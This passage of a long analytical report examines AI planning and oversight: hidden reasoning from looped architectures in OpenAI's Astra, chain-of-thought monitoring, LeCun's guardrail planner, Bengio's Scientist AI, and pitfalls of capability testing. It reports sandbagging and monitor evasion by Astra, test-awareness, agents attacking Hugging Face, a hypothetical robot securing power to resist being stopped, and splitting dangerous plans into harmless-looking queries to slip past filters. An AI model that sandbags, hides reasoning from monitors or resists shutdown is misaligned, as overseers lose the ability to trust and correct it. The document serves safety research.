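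These are all upper limits. A model that could take 5 million hidden steps might do nothing useful with most of them, just as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's unusual depth comes largely from rescaling small tables. But the argument that complicated plots have to show up in the text depends on that limit being low, and several of these designs raise it by a factor of hundreds or more.

### What OpenAI has said about Astra

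On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make less of its thinking visible. The technique was recurrent depth, or looping.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused" and wrote that the "depth of the computation graph" of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* points out that he gave no details and did not deny that Astra uses recurrent depth.

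Writers differ on how certain the looping is. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*, and Understanding AI's newsletter article *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* both treat it as a fact. Kahn also writes that OpenAI's researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Raschka thinks the looping is highly likely, but wrote in September that OpenAI hadn't officially confirmed it and that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

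Pachocki's statement seems to rule out the most extreme designs. A model that did thousands of reasoning steps in hidden numbers would be far more than twice as deep as GPT-4, if OpenAI measures depth roughly as described here. But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture, so outsiders can't turn the comparison into a number. Pachocki also didn't say whether he meant the depth for one token or for a whole answer, and the two could differ enormously for a looped model with a shared cache.

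GPT-4 is also an old model to compare with. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors, which would be roughly three to six years' growth in depth at the rate Sheffield and colleagues expect for ordinary transformers.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that a later version is even harder to monitor in some tests.

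Pachocki promised to share more about Astra's architecture. On 6 September he published an essay, *An Alien Mind* (2026). According to Understanding AI, he explained in it why he thinks monitoring is necessary and what makes it difficult.

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The three dispute this. Korbak and Balesni had been pressing the company to preserve its ability to monitor models' reasoning, and Korbak believes that is why he was fired. In an open letter, the three wrote that this ability is declining across the industry's leading models, and that companies shouldn't adopt anything that reduces it further while they still rely on it for safety. Outsiders can't tell from these statements why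 OpenAI fired them.

### More capable, or built differently?

Pachocki and Korbak both said in September that architecture wasn't the reason for the decline. Pachocki wrote that the trend was negative for reasons "not contingent on architecture changes". Korbak, who was still at OpenAI, attributed the decline to the models becoming more intelligent.

This is plausible because a better model gets more problems right at the first attempt, so its reasoning is shorter and contains fewer false starts for a monitor to read. Raschka notes that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, uses 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol for similar results. He doubts that anyone considers Sol much harder to interpret just because it uses fewer tokens.

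Raschka also argues that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress the chain of thought. It adds computation before the next token, just as extra layers would, and then the model writes the token as usual. Kahn's article wrongly describes the final answer as a looped model's only output in natural language. A looped model can still write pages of reasoning, though it may need to write less, as may any model that does more in each pass.

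Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research consider the cause unclear, but they say the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it. Understanding AI cites one independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without writing anything down were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 solved 20% of such tasks, Astra would solve about 68%. We would expect a jump like that from a much deeper model, but it could also come from training that gave Astra more practice at answering straight away, or from shortcuts that let it guess an answer without working through every step.

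Unlike Redwood's researchers, Pachocki and Korbak knew how OpenAI had built Astra, but they also worked for the company whose model was being criticized.

The two explanations overlap if looping made Astra more capable and more capable models write less, because the architecture and the capability would then both have contributed. It is more useful to ask whether Astra would have been just as hard to monitor if OpenAI had made it equally capable in another way, such as with better training data.

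OpenAI could test this by training two smaller models on the same data, one with loops and one without, until they did equally well on ordinary tasks. If monitors could read one much better than the other, the loops would be the likely cause. If Astra itself can run with different numbers of loops, a quicker test would be to compare its reasoning at each setting on problems it can solve at all of them. OpenAI could also check copies of Astra saved during training. These share the same architecture, so if monitoring got steadily harder as the model improved, that would show capability matters even without a change in design.

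Outsiders could compare Astra with equally capable models from other companies. But they would need to know which of those models use loops, and companies rarely say.

If loops are the main reason models are harder to monitor, a company could restore some of its ability to monitor them by using fewer loops. If the main reason is capability, every company will lose that ability as its models improve, and avoiding loops will only delay the loss.

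### Why a company might want a deeper model

Looping mostly saves memory. Nanbeige's model needs about half the weights of an ordinary 44-layer model, not counting the parts that turn text into numbers and back, so it is cheaper to run on a given set of chips. Looping doesn't save much computation, because the second pass takes as much as the first.

Looped models may also need somewhat less computation to train. Raschka describes a September 2026 study, *SMELT*, that compared looped and ordinary models with the same computation per token, total size and cache. *SMELT* estimated that the looped models needed 6.8–18% less training computation to predict text equally well. Kahn mentions studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50–90% less computing power. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the extra computation needed to repeat every layer, and with the much smaller saving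 in *SMELT*. They may come from comparing models with the same number of stored weights, or from unusual tasks. Even a 10% saving gives companies a strong incentive to use looped models when training a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Moving the reasoning out of text altogether could save more computation, because a model has to run once for each token it writes, and it may write thousands before it answers. If one hidden step could replace several written ones, the model would answer faster and cost less to run.

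Efforts to save money can also reduce hidden depth, and probably already have, without anyone intending it. To cut costs, many companies now use mixture-of-experts models, in which each token goes through only a small part of the network. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' software gave a depth of 4,096 for a model of this type with 11 billion parameters in use per token, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses all of its parameters for every token. A little of this difference arises because the first model was processing a much shorter text, but text length has only a small effect on depth.

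Kahn gives another commercial reason, which is that competitors have less to copy if part of the reasoning never appears as text. In distillation, a competitor trains a cheaper model on a better model's outputs, and written reasoning is especially useful for this because it shows how to reach the answer. American companies have accused Chinese ones of large-scale distillation.

But a company can keep its models' reasoning from competitors without changing the architecture. OpenAI has hidden most of its models' reasoning from users since its first reasoning model, while its own staff and monitoring software could still read it. The risk that competitors will copy the reasoning is therefore a poor reason to stop models from writing it out.

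### What holds companies back

Deeper designs are harder to train. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass brought only small gains, slowed training and made it less stable. They also found that converting a finished ordinary model into a looped one gave worse results than training a looped model from scratch, so a company can't easily try the idea on a model it already has.

A more basic problem is that latent reasoning loses much of the parallelism that made transformers cheap to train. An ordinary transformer training on a novel can work on every position at once, because the next word is already in the book. If the input to step 500 is the output of step 499, the steps have to run one after another. There are also no human examples of the hidden steps to imitate, since each step is a list of 8,192 numbers and people write their reasoning in words.

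The other drawback is losing the readable reasoning, which would affect developers first. Engineers read a model's reasoning to find out why it failed or whether it cheated in training. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face, said that not having the agents' chains of thought "would have greatly undermined our investigation". OpenAI has since put more money into monitoring reasoning as it happens, and moving much further towards hidden reasoning would undermine that investment.

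How much the loss of readable reasoning deters a company depends on whether the company notices it. The company sees the savings in memory and computation in its monthly bills, but readable reasoning may matter most during a rare, serious failure.

### The fear of a precedent

Greenblatt wrote that the report about Astra might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Raschka calls looping a tiny change to the architecture and thinks better training explains most of Astra's success.

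These views conflict less than they appear to, because several experts in Kahn's article worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about what other companies would do next. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might.

Astra wouldn't be the first looped model. The idea dates from 2018, and Nanbeige and ByteDance have both released small ones. ByteDance's Ouro runs its 48 layers four times. But competitors learn more from a leading company's success than from a small research model, because the main doubt about such techniques is whether they work at full size.

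Another fear is that a series of modest increases in depth will add up to a large one. If each new generation of models is twice as deep as the one before, every developer can truthfully say that its model is within a factor of two of the last. But after four generations, the 60-layer example would go from 5,160 steps to 82,560. The highest figure that Sheffield and colleagues found for an open model that reasons in text is below 17,000.

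Companies may not go that far, since Nanbeige's results suggest that extra loops soon stop being worth the extra computation. The bigger danger may be that a company gets used to models with a little hidden recurrence and then adopts a design like Coconut when it becomes practical. Sheffield and colleagues add that deeply recurrent models may take a lot of work to build, but that it may then be easy to connect them so they exchange internal numbers instead of text. Investigators could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face largely because they could read the agents' messages to each other.

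Kokotajlo asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with careful technical specifications. Redwood Research wants companies to report how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow. OpenAI has said that it won't accept a decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit, but Gizmodo notes that it didn't say how it would define that limit. A standard that counted only loops would miss the largest increases in the table, which come from shared caches, hidden reasoning steps and memory that people can't read.

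## Would the designs proposed to replace language models be safer planners?

Looped layers and hidden reasoning steps modify language models, but some researchers expect a different kind of system to surpass language models. If they are right, weak planning in language models is reassuring only for now, because developers who want better planners will build the other system.

Steven Byrnes (2023) makes this argument in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*. He researches AI safety and worries that AI could kill everyone, but he doubts that language models will be the AI that does it. He was annoyed at how often people treated that doubt as an answer to the worry. One of his examples is an essay by the writer Venkatesh Rao, who concluded that a model trained on internet text won't become a powerful agent, though an AI trained in a robot body could. Byrnes replies that people will then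 build AIs with robot bodies, so Rao should have asked whether those would be dangerous. In "Why I am not an AI doomer", the blogger Sarah Constantin accepted that artificial general intelligence would by default kill everyone, and disputed only that scaling up language models would produce it soon.

In June 2026, Byrnes added a note regretting the word "plateau". He points out that chess engines keep improving, with each version of Stockfish easily beating the one before, but they won't take over the world. He now says language models may keep improving at some things while staying bad at others that matter more. Rising benchmark scores don't refute this revised claim unless the benchmarks test those more important abilities.

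Byrnes mostly withholds his reasons for believing that the gap exists, because he thinks they might help someone build dangerous AI sooner. Readers therefore can't check them, but his main point doesn't depend on them. Anyone who believes that language models will stay limited still has to ask what will replace them, and when. Byrnes thinks 10 or 20 years is more than enough time for researchers to invent and scale up something new.

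Byrnes expects the replacement for language models to work more like a brain, using model-based reinforcement learning. Such a system learns how the world works and picks the actions it predicts will score best on a built-in measure of how well things are going, loosely like pain, hunger and curiosity in people. In 2023, Byrnes saw reinforcement learning as central to the brain but only a final step in training language models. Developers have since made reinforcement learning a much bigger part of that training, so language models may be acquiring some of what he thought they lacked.

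### How a model-based planner works

MuZero, a program that DeepMind published in 2019, is a good example. It learned Go, chess, the Japanese game shogi and dozens of Atari video games, although nobody gave it a simulator of the games to plan with. To choose a move in Go, it works like this:

1. A network turns the current position into a list of numbers.
2. A second network takes this list and a candidate move, and predicts the list for the next position, along with any immediate reward.
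3. A third network estimates which further moves look promising and how well the game will go from there.
4. The program repeats the second and third steps from the predicted positions, spending most of its effort on the promising lines. In Go it did this 800 times per move.
5. It plays the move that came out best, sees how the opponent actually replies, and starts again.

The planner scores a line of moves by adding the rewards it predicts along the way to the estimated value of the final position. The family moving to Toronto could use the same method. Suppose that giving notice on the flat now saves €1,000 in rent, but there is a 30% chance that the visas arrive late and the family spends €6,000 on a hotel. A planner that looks one step ahead counts only the €1,000 gain. One that looks two steps ahead gets 1,000 − 0.3 × 6,000 = −€800, so it waits. Next month it plans again, using whatever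 the consulate has sent by then.

A transformer that answers immediately has to fit all its lookahead into a fixed number of layers. MuZero runs the same prediction network again for each further step, so its operator can make it search further by giving it more time. In the star-graph experiment, small transformers failed on long lines largely because they didn't learn how to trace them during training. MuZero doesn't have to learn how to search, because its programmers wrote the search procedure.

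This design also lacks the other two limits claimed for language models. MuZero's predictions are lists of numbers that don't have to match anything a person would recognise as a board position, so most of its reasoning is unreadable. Someone could still log the moves it considered, which would show what it was planning but not why. It also has a goal in a plain sense, because it picks whatever scores highest.

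MuZero is harmless because its world model covers only the game it was trained on. A copy trained on Go can't plan a burglary, however long it searches. A dangerous version would need a world model that included people, companies and computer networks.

### Getting from New York to Paris

Yann LeCun argues that language models drift off course as their errors compound. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion and is trying to build broad world models. In *World Models*, the slides for an April lecture, LeCun (2026) claims that agents built on language models go straight from a situation to an action and cannot predict what the action will do. His own design predicts the results of possible actions and searches for a sequence that completes the task.

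LeCun's proposed design plans at several levels because predicting every detail of a long task would be hopeless. For example, someone in an office at New York University who wants to go to Paris first chooses an airline and an airport. Getting to the airport becomes a subgoal for the next level down, which chooses a taxi over a train. The level below that works out how to get down to the street. The higher levels leave out detail so that they can predict further ahead.

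Planning at several levels greatly reduces how far ahead the planner has to look at once. A ten-hour journey at ten muscle movements a second takes 360,000 movements. If each step at one level stands for 71 steps at the level below, three levels cover about 358,000 movements, and the planner never has to look more than 71 steps ahead.

LeCun's argument about errors in language models also applies to the design he proposes. His slides describe a world model that uses each prediction as input to the next, as a language model does with its words, so an early mistake can spoil all the later predictions. Planning at several levels shortens the chain of predictions, and checking the real situation after each action corrects mistakes. Both methods help, but agents built on language models can use them too.

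LeCun's description of language models is also too strong for 2026. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme before writing the line that led up to it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of a set of hard new planning problems. LeCun's planners are still at an early stage. The slides show robots that get an image of the goal and search for movements whose predicted outcome comes close to it. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), LeCun said that "at the very best" researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-like intelligence.

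He told the same audience that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous", so he doesn't regard bad planning as a safety feature. The robot tests described earlier support him, since capable language models often left a hazard behind while carrying out a harmless instruction.

### Guardrails inside the planner

LeCun thinks his design would be safer because the planner has to satisfy two kinds of objective. The task objective measures how far the predicted result is from what the user asked for. Guardrail objectives add a cost whenever a predicted situation along the way breaks a safety rule. The planner looks for the actions with the lowest total:

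total cost = task cost at the end + guardrail costs at every step

For the robot with the knife in the earlier safety tests, leaving the knife on the table near the child might add a guardrail penalty of 100, while walking to the drawer would add 1 for the extra time, so the robot would put the knife in the drawer.

LeCun (2024) describes the aim as systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". A language model learns from examples to refuse harmful requests, and an unusual enough prompt may bypass that training. LeCun's planner would score every candidate plan against the guardrails, whatever the user typed. That is an advantage, provided the guardrails cover the danger and the world model predicts it.

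Byrnes thinks LeCun hasn't dealt with the hard part of making his design safe. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* examines the 2022 paper in which LeCun first set out the design. In that version, a module called the intrinsic cost measures the system's "discomfort", and the system acts to keep discomfort low over the long run. LeCun suggested that the module might include pain, hunger and curiosity, along with social drives such as enjoying people's praise and disliking their pain. He wanted the module to be unchangeable so that the system couldn't drift towards bad behaviour.

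Byrnes argues that the first three drives would work against human control. A robot that avoids hunger, meaning a flat battery, does better if nobody can stop it recharging, so a capable one would have a reason to secure its own power supply. Removing hunger wouldn't help much, because a system that only wants to design a better solar cell also does better with more resources and no interruptions. Treating the robot kindly wouldn't be enough either, because people with no concern for others also feel hunger and pain, and they don't reliably repay kindness.

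The social drives are meant to balance this, but LeCun described them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how they might work. He imagines paying people to watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame for whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. A network learns to predict the ratings, and the developers then freeze it and install it in the robot. A robot that straps people to beds and keeps them on heroin might then get excellent scores, because the people are delirious and keep thanking it.

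Nobody would have rated frames like those, so the network's ratings of them would be guesses. LeCun's design adds a second guess, because a separate part, the critic, learns to estimate the future discomfort each plan will lead to. Both guesses are also subject to the weakness of tree search, which tends to pick plans whose scores are too high. In one of Byrnes's examples, an AI that enjoys films of happy people finds that certain odd textures make a film score even higher, and starts making films full of them.

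Suppose a guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000, and the planner considers 10,000 harmful plans that would each do the task better than any safe plan. If the guardrail's mistakes are independent, there is a 63% chance that it passes at least one harmful plan, in which case the planner will choose a harmful one.

### Does LeCun have an answer?

LeCun doesn't seem to have replied to Byrnes's post. Elsewhere he has treated AI safety as an engineering problem, like making cars or aircraft safe, and has argued that intelligence doesn't by itself create a drive to dominate.

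The second argument doesn't address Byrnes's point, because the robot with the flat battery secures its power supply to help with something else, not out of a wish to dominate anyone. The engineering comparison is better. Engineers made flying safe through testing, backup systems and the study of crashes, and the makers of a factory robot can learn in the same way when it breaks things. But this approach would fail for a system that could hide its faults or resist correction, which is the kind Byrnes mostly worries about.

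LeCun's recent descriptions also avoid part of the objection. The 2026 slides include a task objective and guardrails but no mention of hunger or pain. AMI Labs is aiming at uses such as industrial control, robotics and healthcare, where a planner could get one limited task at a time. But the guardrails would still be hard to specify. For example, a rule against knives on the table near children permits a knife on a chair.

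Another writer's reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests changes to LeCun's architecture that might solve the problems Byrnes raised. Byrnes thinks a solution may exist, since human brains somehow produce kindness, but he rejects the defence that LeCun's paper was only an early sketch. He argues that if someone proposed to engineer a new intelligent species and spent only a few sentences on whether it would care about people, everyone should stop the other work until they had settled that question.

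### A predictor with no goals

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, wants to keep the world model and leave out the goal. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose Scientist AI, which would explain and predict events but not act. They argue that current training gives AI systems goals nobody intended, partly by having them imitate people, who want to survive, and partly by rewarding them for results.

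*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose core, the Predictor, takes a statement in ordinary language and gives the probability that it is true. Two features of the Predictor's training are meant to keep it free of goals.

First, the developers label the training text. For a claim such as "the Earth is flat", the label records only the fact that someone wrote it, so the Predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true and find the best explanation for why someone made it. The developers label proven theorems, direct measurements and program outputs as facts. People can later use the factual label to ask whether something is true, whereas an ordinary language model would tend to continue with what a person might say.

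Second, the Predictor's training must not depend on the effects of its answers. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, where Bengio is scientific director, illustrates the danger with a footballer who is playing for Brazil in the World Cup and also trying to predict the result. He can make his prediction accurate by forecasting a defeat and then playing badly. The Predictor trains on a fixed set of past data, so it can't improve its score by changing events.

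Before releasing an answer, software around the Predictor uses it to estimate how likely a specified harm is if the answer is released and if it is withheld. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would and a 30% chance that telling the user this would lead to harm, so the software withholds the answer.

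The software withholds any answer that raises the odds of harm by more than a chosen factor. If the chance of harm were 1% without the answer and 30% with it, the odds would rise from 1:99 to 3:7, or about 42 times.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor by accident:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Suppose randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and *C* is the most by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 1,000, the chance that a trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most 0.1%.

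Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Suppose an unsafe chatbot can do such harm only if the Predictor misjudges 100 conversational turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors make any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the share making all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But one misconception, such as a poor grasp of how loneliness affects people, could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If one Predictor in a million had such a misconception, *R* would be at least one in a million.

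The theorem is simple algebra once *C* exists, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute *C* or *R* directly in practice. They also specify what the labelling of the text must achieve without giving a finished method. So the proof shows which assumptions the Predictor's safety depends on, and those assumptions still need testing.

### What could an agent do with it?

The bound covers only dangers that come from the Predictor itself. *LLMs as a Planning Overhang*, a 2024 essay, raises the separate problem that a planner without goals can serve someone or something that has them.

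People who worried about AI once expected the first agents to be weak at everything. Such an agent might pursue a bad goal, but it would have no more influence than an ordinary person who planned badly, and developers could learn from its failures. Instead, language models became good at planning and forecasting while pursuing few goals of their own, so the first agent that does pursue its own goal can ask them for help. The essay compares this to a hardware overhang, in which so many powerful computers already exist that a new AI program can spread or improve as soon as someone writes it.

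The agents on OpenAI's message board have since shown that language models can pursue a goal quite persistently, so the essay's description of these models as harmless tools is out of date. The essay's argument applies better to Scientist AI, which is supposed to have excellent foresight and no goals.

Bengio accepts that Scientist AI could be turned into an agent. He and his co-authors wrote in 2025 that a bad actor could do this by asking it what to do to reach a goal, then telling it what happened after each action. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said the user could ask how likely a given action is to achieve their goal. A short program could ask this about a hundred possible actions, take the one most likely to succeed, and repeat. This is the same loop MuZero uses, with the Predictor as the world model.

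The software that withholds harmful answers would stop some of this, but a patient agent could break a dangerous plan into questions that each look harmless. Suppose every answer raises the odds of a disaster by 1%, well under the limit, and the increases multiply. After 500 answers, the odds are about 145 times higher, so a risk of 1 in 1,000 has become about 1 in 8. Bengio and colleagues recognise that small risks can add up like this, and say that a developer would have to check the whole series of answers as well as each one. Someone who stole the Predictor could run it without the protective software. Bengio and colleagues say that preventing misuse will also take security measures and laws.

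Bengio now wants to build the agent himself. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a version in which the surrounding software receives the goal and makes the plan. The Predictor forecasts the results, and the action goes ahead only if the forecast meets fixed safety criteria. In the interview, Bengio said, much as Byrnes does, that the main difficulty is that a clever planner will find the cases a weaker guardrail gets wrong. His remedy is for the Predictor to estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that the system can reject a plan when reliability is low. This could help a great deal if those estimates are accurate, but a planner could also find cases where the Predictor rates a wrong answer as reliable.

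*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the design would have the same kind of failures as agents. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, also reports the criticism that the design may arrive too late to matter because the leading companies are moving so fast.

The overhang argument doesn't refute Bengio's narrower claim that a Predictor with no goals wouldn't scheme against its developers, which would be a big improvement on a system that might. The Predictor could also check the plans of other companies' agents, which is the first use Bengio has in mind. But its lack of goals protects people only from the Predictor itself. The better it forecasts, the more useful it becomes to any agent that can question it freely.

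### Should anyone build long-term planners?

*LLMs as a Planning Overhang* considers two responses. Governments could restrict agents and encourage tools. Alternatively, since the essay's author expects people to build agents anyway, researchers could speed up work on agents and slow down work on planning tools, so that the first real agents have fewer tools to use. One commenter objected that nobody can develop dangerous AI first and then expect everyone else to stop when they do. Another wanted to ban agents that maximise a goal and meet the demand with language models in scaffolds. This commenter compared the ban to the restraint on human cloning, which has held even though geneticists would surely love to clone people.

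Michael Cohen, Bengio and three co-authors had already proposed a similar ban in *Science* in 2024. They were concerned with long-term planning agents, which choose plans by how well they expect the plans to serve a goal over a long period. If people can withhold such an agent's reward, a sufficiently capable one does better by making sure they can't, which gives it a reason to deceive them or take control. It could also recognise a safety test and behave well until the test was over, so Cohen and his co-authors don't think testing could show that it was safe. They want governments to ban developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and to control the resources needed to make them.

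A ban is a much simpler policy than Scientist AI, and it doesn't depend on finding the right objectives. The two also complement each other, which is presumably why Bengio and Cohen have worked on both. The ban would cover the agents that might misuse a Predictor, and a Predictor would give companies something valuable to sell without breaking the ban.

Controlling resources works best if dangerous planners need huge data centres, but Byrnes thinks they might not. He estimates that the human brain does less computation per second than one good graphics chip, so a brain-like system might need no more computing power than GPT-4 did, and possibly far less. He also suspects that pausing giant training runs would push researchers towards inventing better algorithms, which he considers the dangerous part.

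Regulators would also have to decide what counts as building an agent. A company could train a predictor that only answers questions, and a customer could write a short program that queries it in a loop. Together they would have built a long-term planning agent, though neither had trained one.

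## How would anyone know that the limits no longer hold?

If a customer can turn a predictor into a planning agent with a short program, testing the predictor alone shows little about what people could do with it. To argue that a system is too limited to carry out a dangerous plan, a developer has to test the strongest version anyone could build from it and guess how much stronger that version will be by the next test.

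### Testing for something a model can't do

Nobody can test directly whether an agent could take over a bank's network and hold it for a month, because the test would be a crime. Testers instead look for an easier ability that the plan requires. For example, the agent would have to notice when an administrator locked it out and then find another way in. If it can't do that once on a practice network, it can't keep doing it for a month on a real one. But an agent that passes this test might still fail at the full plan.

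The plan also has to depend on the easier task. Suppose testers had asked single agents in June 2026 to plan a whole break-in. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July might well have failed that test, but they got in without such a plan.

Once testers have chosen the tasks, they try to get the model's best performance. They provide tools, a large budget and many attempts, and train a copy of the model on similar tasks. In December 2023, OpenAI set out plans to do this in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. According to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, the company would repeat the tests at least once per doubling of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes similar commitments by other developers, who typically plan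 to test during training, before release and after release.

In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi argues that no team of testers can get a model to do as much as internet users will after its release, so developers should set their danger levels low enough to allow for what testers miss.

A few failed attempts are also weak evidence that a model can't do a task. If an agent fails all ten of its attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a success rate above 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. AISI gave each model only ten attempts at its 32-step attack, and 300 would be very expensive.

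### How a safety margin runs out

Here is an example with invented numbers. A red team decides that an agent becomes too dangerous once it succeeds at 40-hour hacking projects in half of its attempts, which means its 50% time horizon has reached 40 hours. In January, the horizon is 5 hours with the best set-up the testers can find. The next test is in July, and the developer assumes that better tools and training could at most quadruple the horizon by then, to 20 hours. That is half the danger level, so the developer approves the system.

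| Month (invented example) | What changes | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| January | First test | 5 hours |
| February | A better scaffold doubles it | 10 hours |
| March | Further reinforcement learning multiplies it by 2.5 | 25 hours |
| May | A larger token budget multiplies it by 1.6 | 40 hours |

The margin is gone by May, two months before the next test. Nobody has trained a new model from scratch, and each change brought less than the fourfold improvement the developer allowed for. But together the changes multiply to an eightfold improvement, and a different team or customer may have made each one.

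Real models have improved a great deal without much change in their pre-training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pre-training loss, which is the average penalty for a model's predictions before any later training. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (IT之家), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index that combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. Reinforcement learning probably accounts for much of the difference.

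A developer that schedules its tests by computing power could miss improvements like these. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* points out that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully within a fivefold increase in compute. It concludes that a model's risk could change within a threefold increase or less, which is a good reason to test often. But the better scaffold and larger token budget in the invented example use no training compute, so a developer would also need to retest after changes like these.

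The example's use of "half the time" as the threshold is a worse problem. If the agent's results follow METR's usual curve, it already had about an 11% chance of completing a 40-hour project in January (odds of 5 to 40). Ten independent attempts, if none were caught, would give a 69% chance of at least one success. To keep the success rate of a single attempt below 1%, the horizon would have to be under about 24 minutes. So unless failed attempts have serious consequences for the attacker, a time horizon well below the length of a harmful project isn't evidence that the agent can't complete it.

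### Why a low score can mislead

The most common mistake is to test a model with poor tools. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness but 99.9% with OpenAI's own features. The lower score may be fairer for comparing companies, but an argument that a model is safe because it lacks an ability has to use the higher one, since users can have those features too.

A test can also be too easy to show how capable the strongest models are, as with METR's tasks above 16 hours, or it can leave out the relevant skill. Jakub Pachocki's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, describes how suddenly models can gain a skill. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year. After it switched to a model with better pre-training, groundbreaking results began to come out one after another. Pachocki expects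 the next improvements in pre-training to bring more "transformative capabilities", but writes that he doesn't know what they will be and that "we may not be testing for them today".

Test results may also mislead when models recognise that they are being tested. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's finding that simply telling Astra that a monitor is reading its chain of thought can make it shorten that reasoning disproportionately. At Anthropic, larger models have been getting better scores on automated tests for misaligned behaviour. IT之家 gives scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. Kaplan warned that this trend is harder to interpret because the models are increasingly aware of being tested. The same awareness could distort tests of ability. A model that notices it may be being tested on whether it will break into a network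 may hold back, and the tester may record this as a failure.

A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that when its testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without being detected. This doesn't show that Astra does so when nobody asks it to. OpenAI also saw no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, which suggests that it may be able to evade monitors only on tasks that need little reasoning. But when a model fails a test and its written reasoning shows no sign of sandbagging, a developer can no longer assume that the model lacks the ability.

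Training a copy of the model to succeed at the test tasks is a partial remedy, because it rewards the model for showing what it can do. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends some such training to test how well a model can evade a monitor. But too much training may teach the model new skills instead of revealing the ones it already had.

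All of these errors make a model look less capable than it is, so running more tests of the same kind won't average them out the way it would random errors.

### What developers do when they can't show inability

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) set two danger levels. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could create new ones. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. The levels cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Long-range autonomy and sandbagging were only "research categories", for which OpenAI was still developing tests. So OpenAI had no danger level for long-term planning itself, although planning contributes to all three risks it tracked.

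On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and it then treated the model as though it had. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and many of those workloads were still on hold on 18 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI also extended its strictest monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that staff who receive an alert about a likely serious violation must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for whatever it covers.

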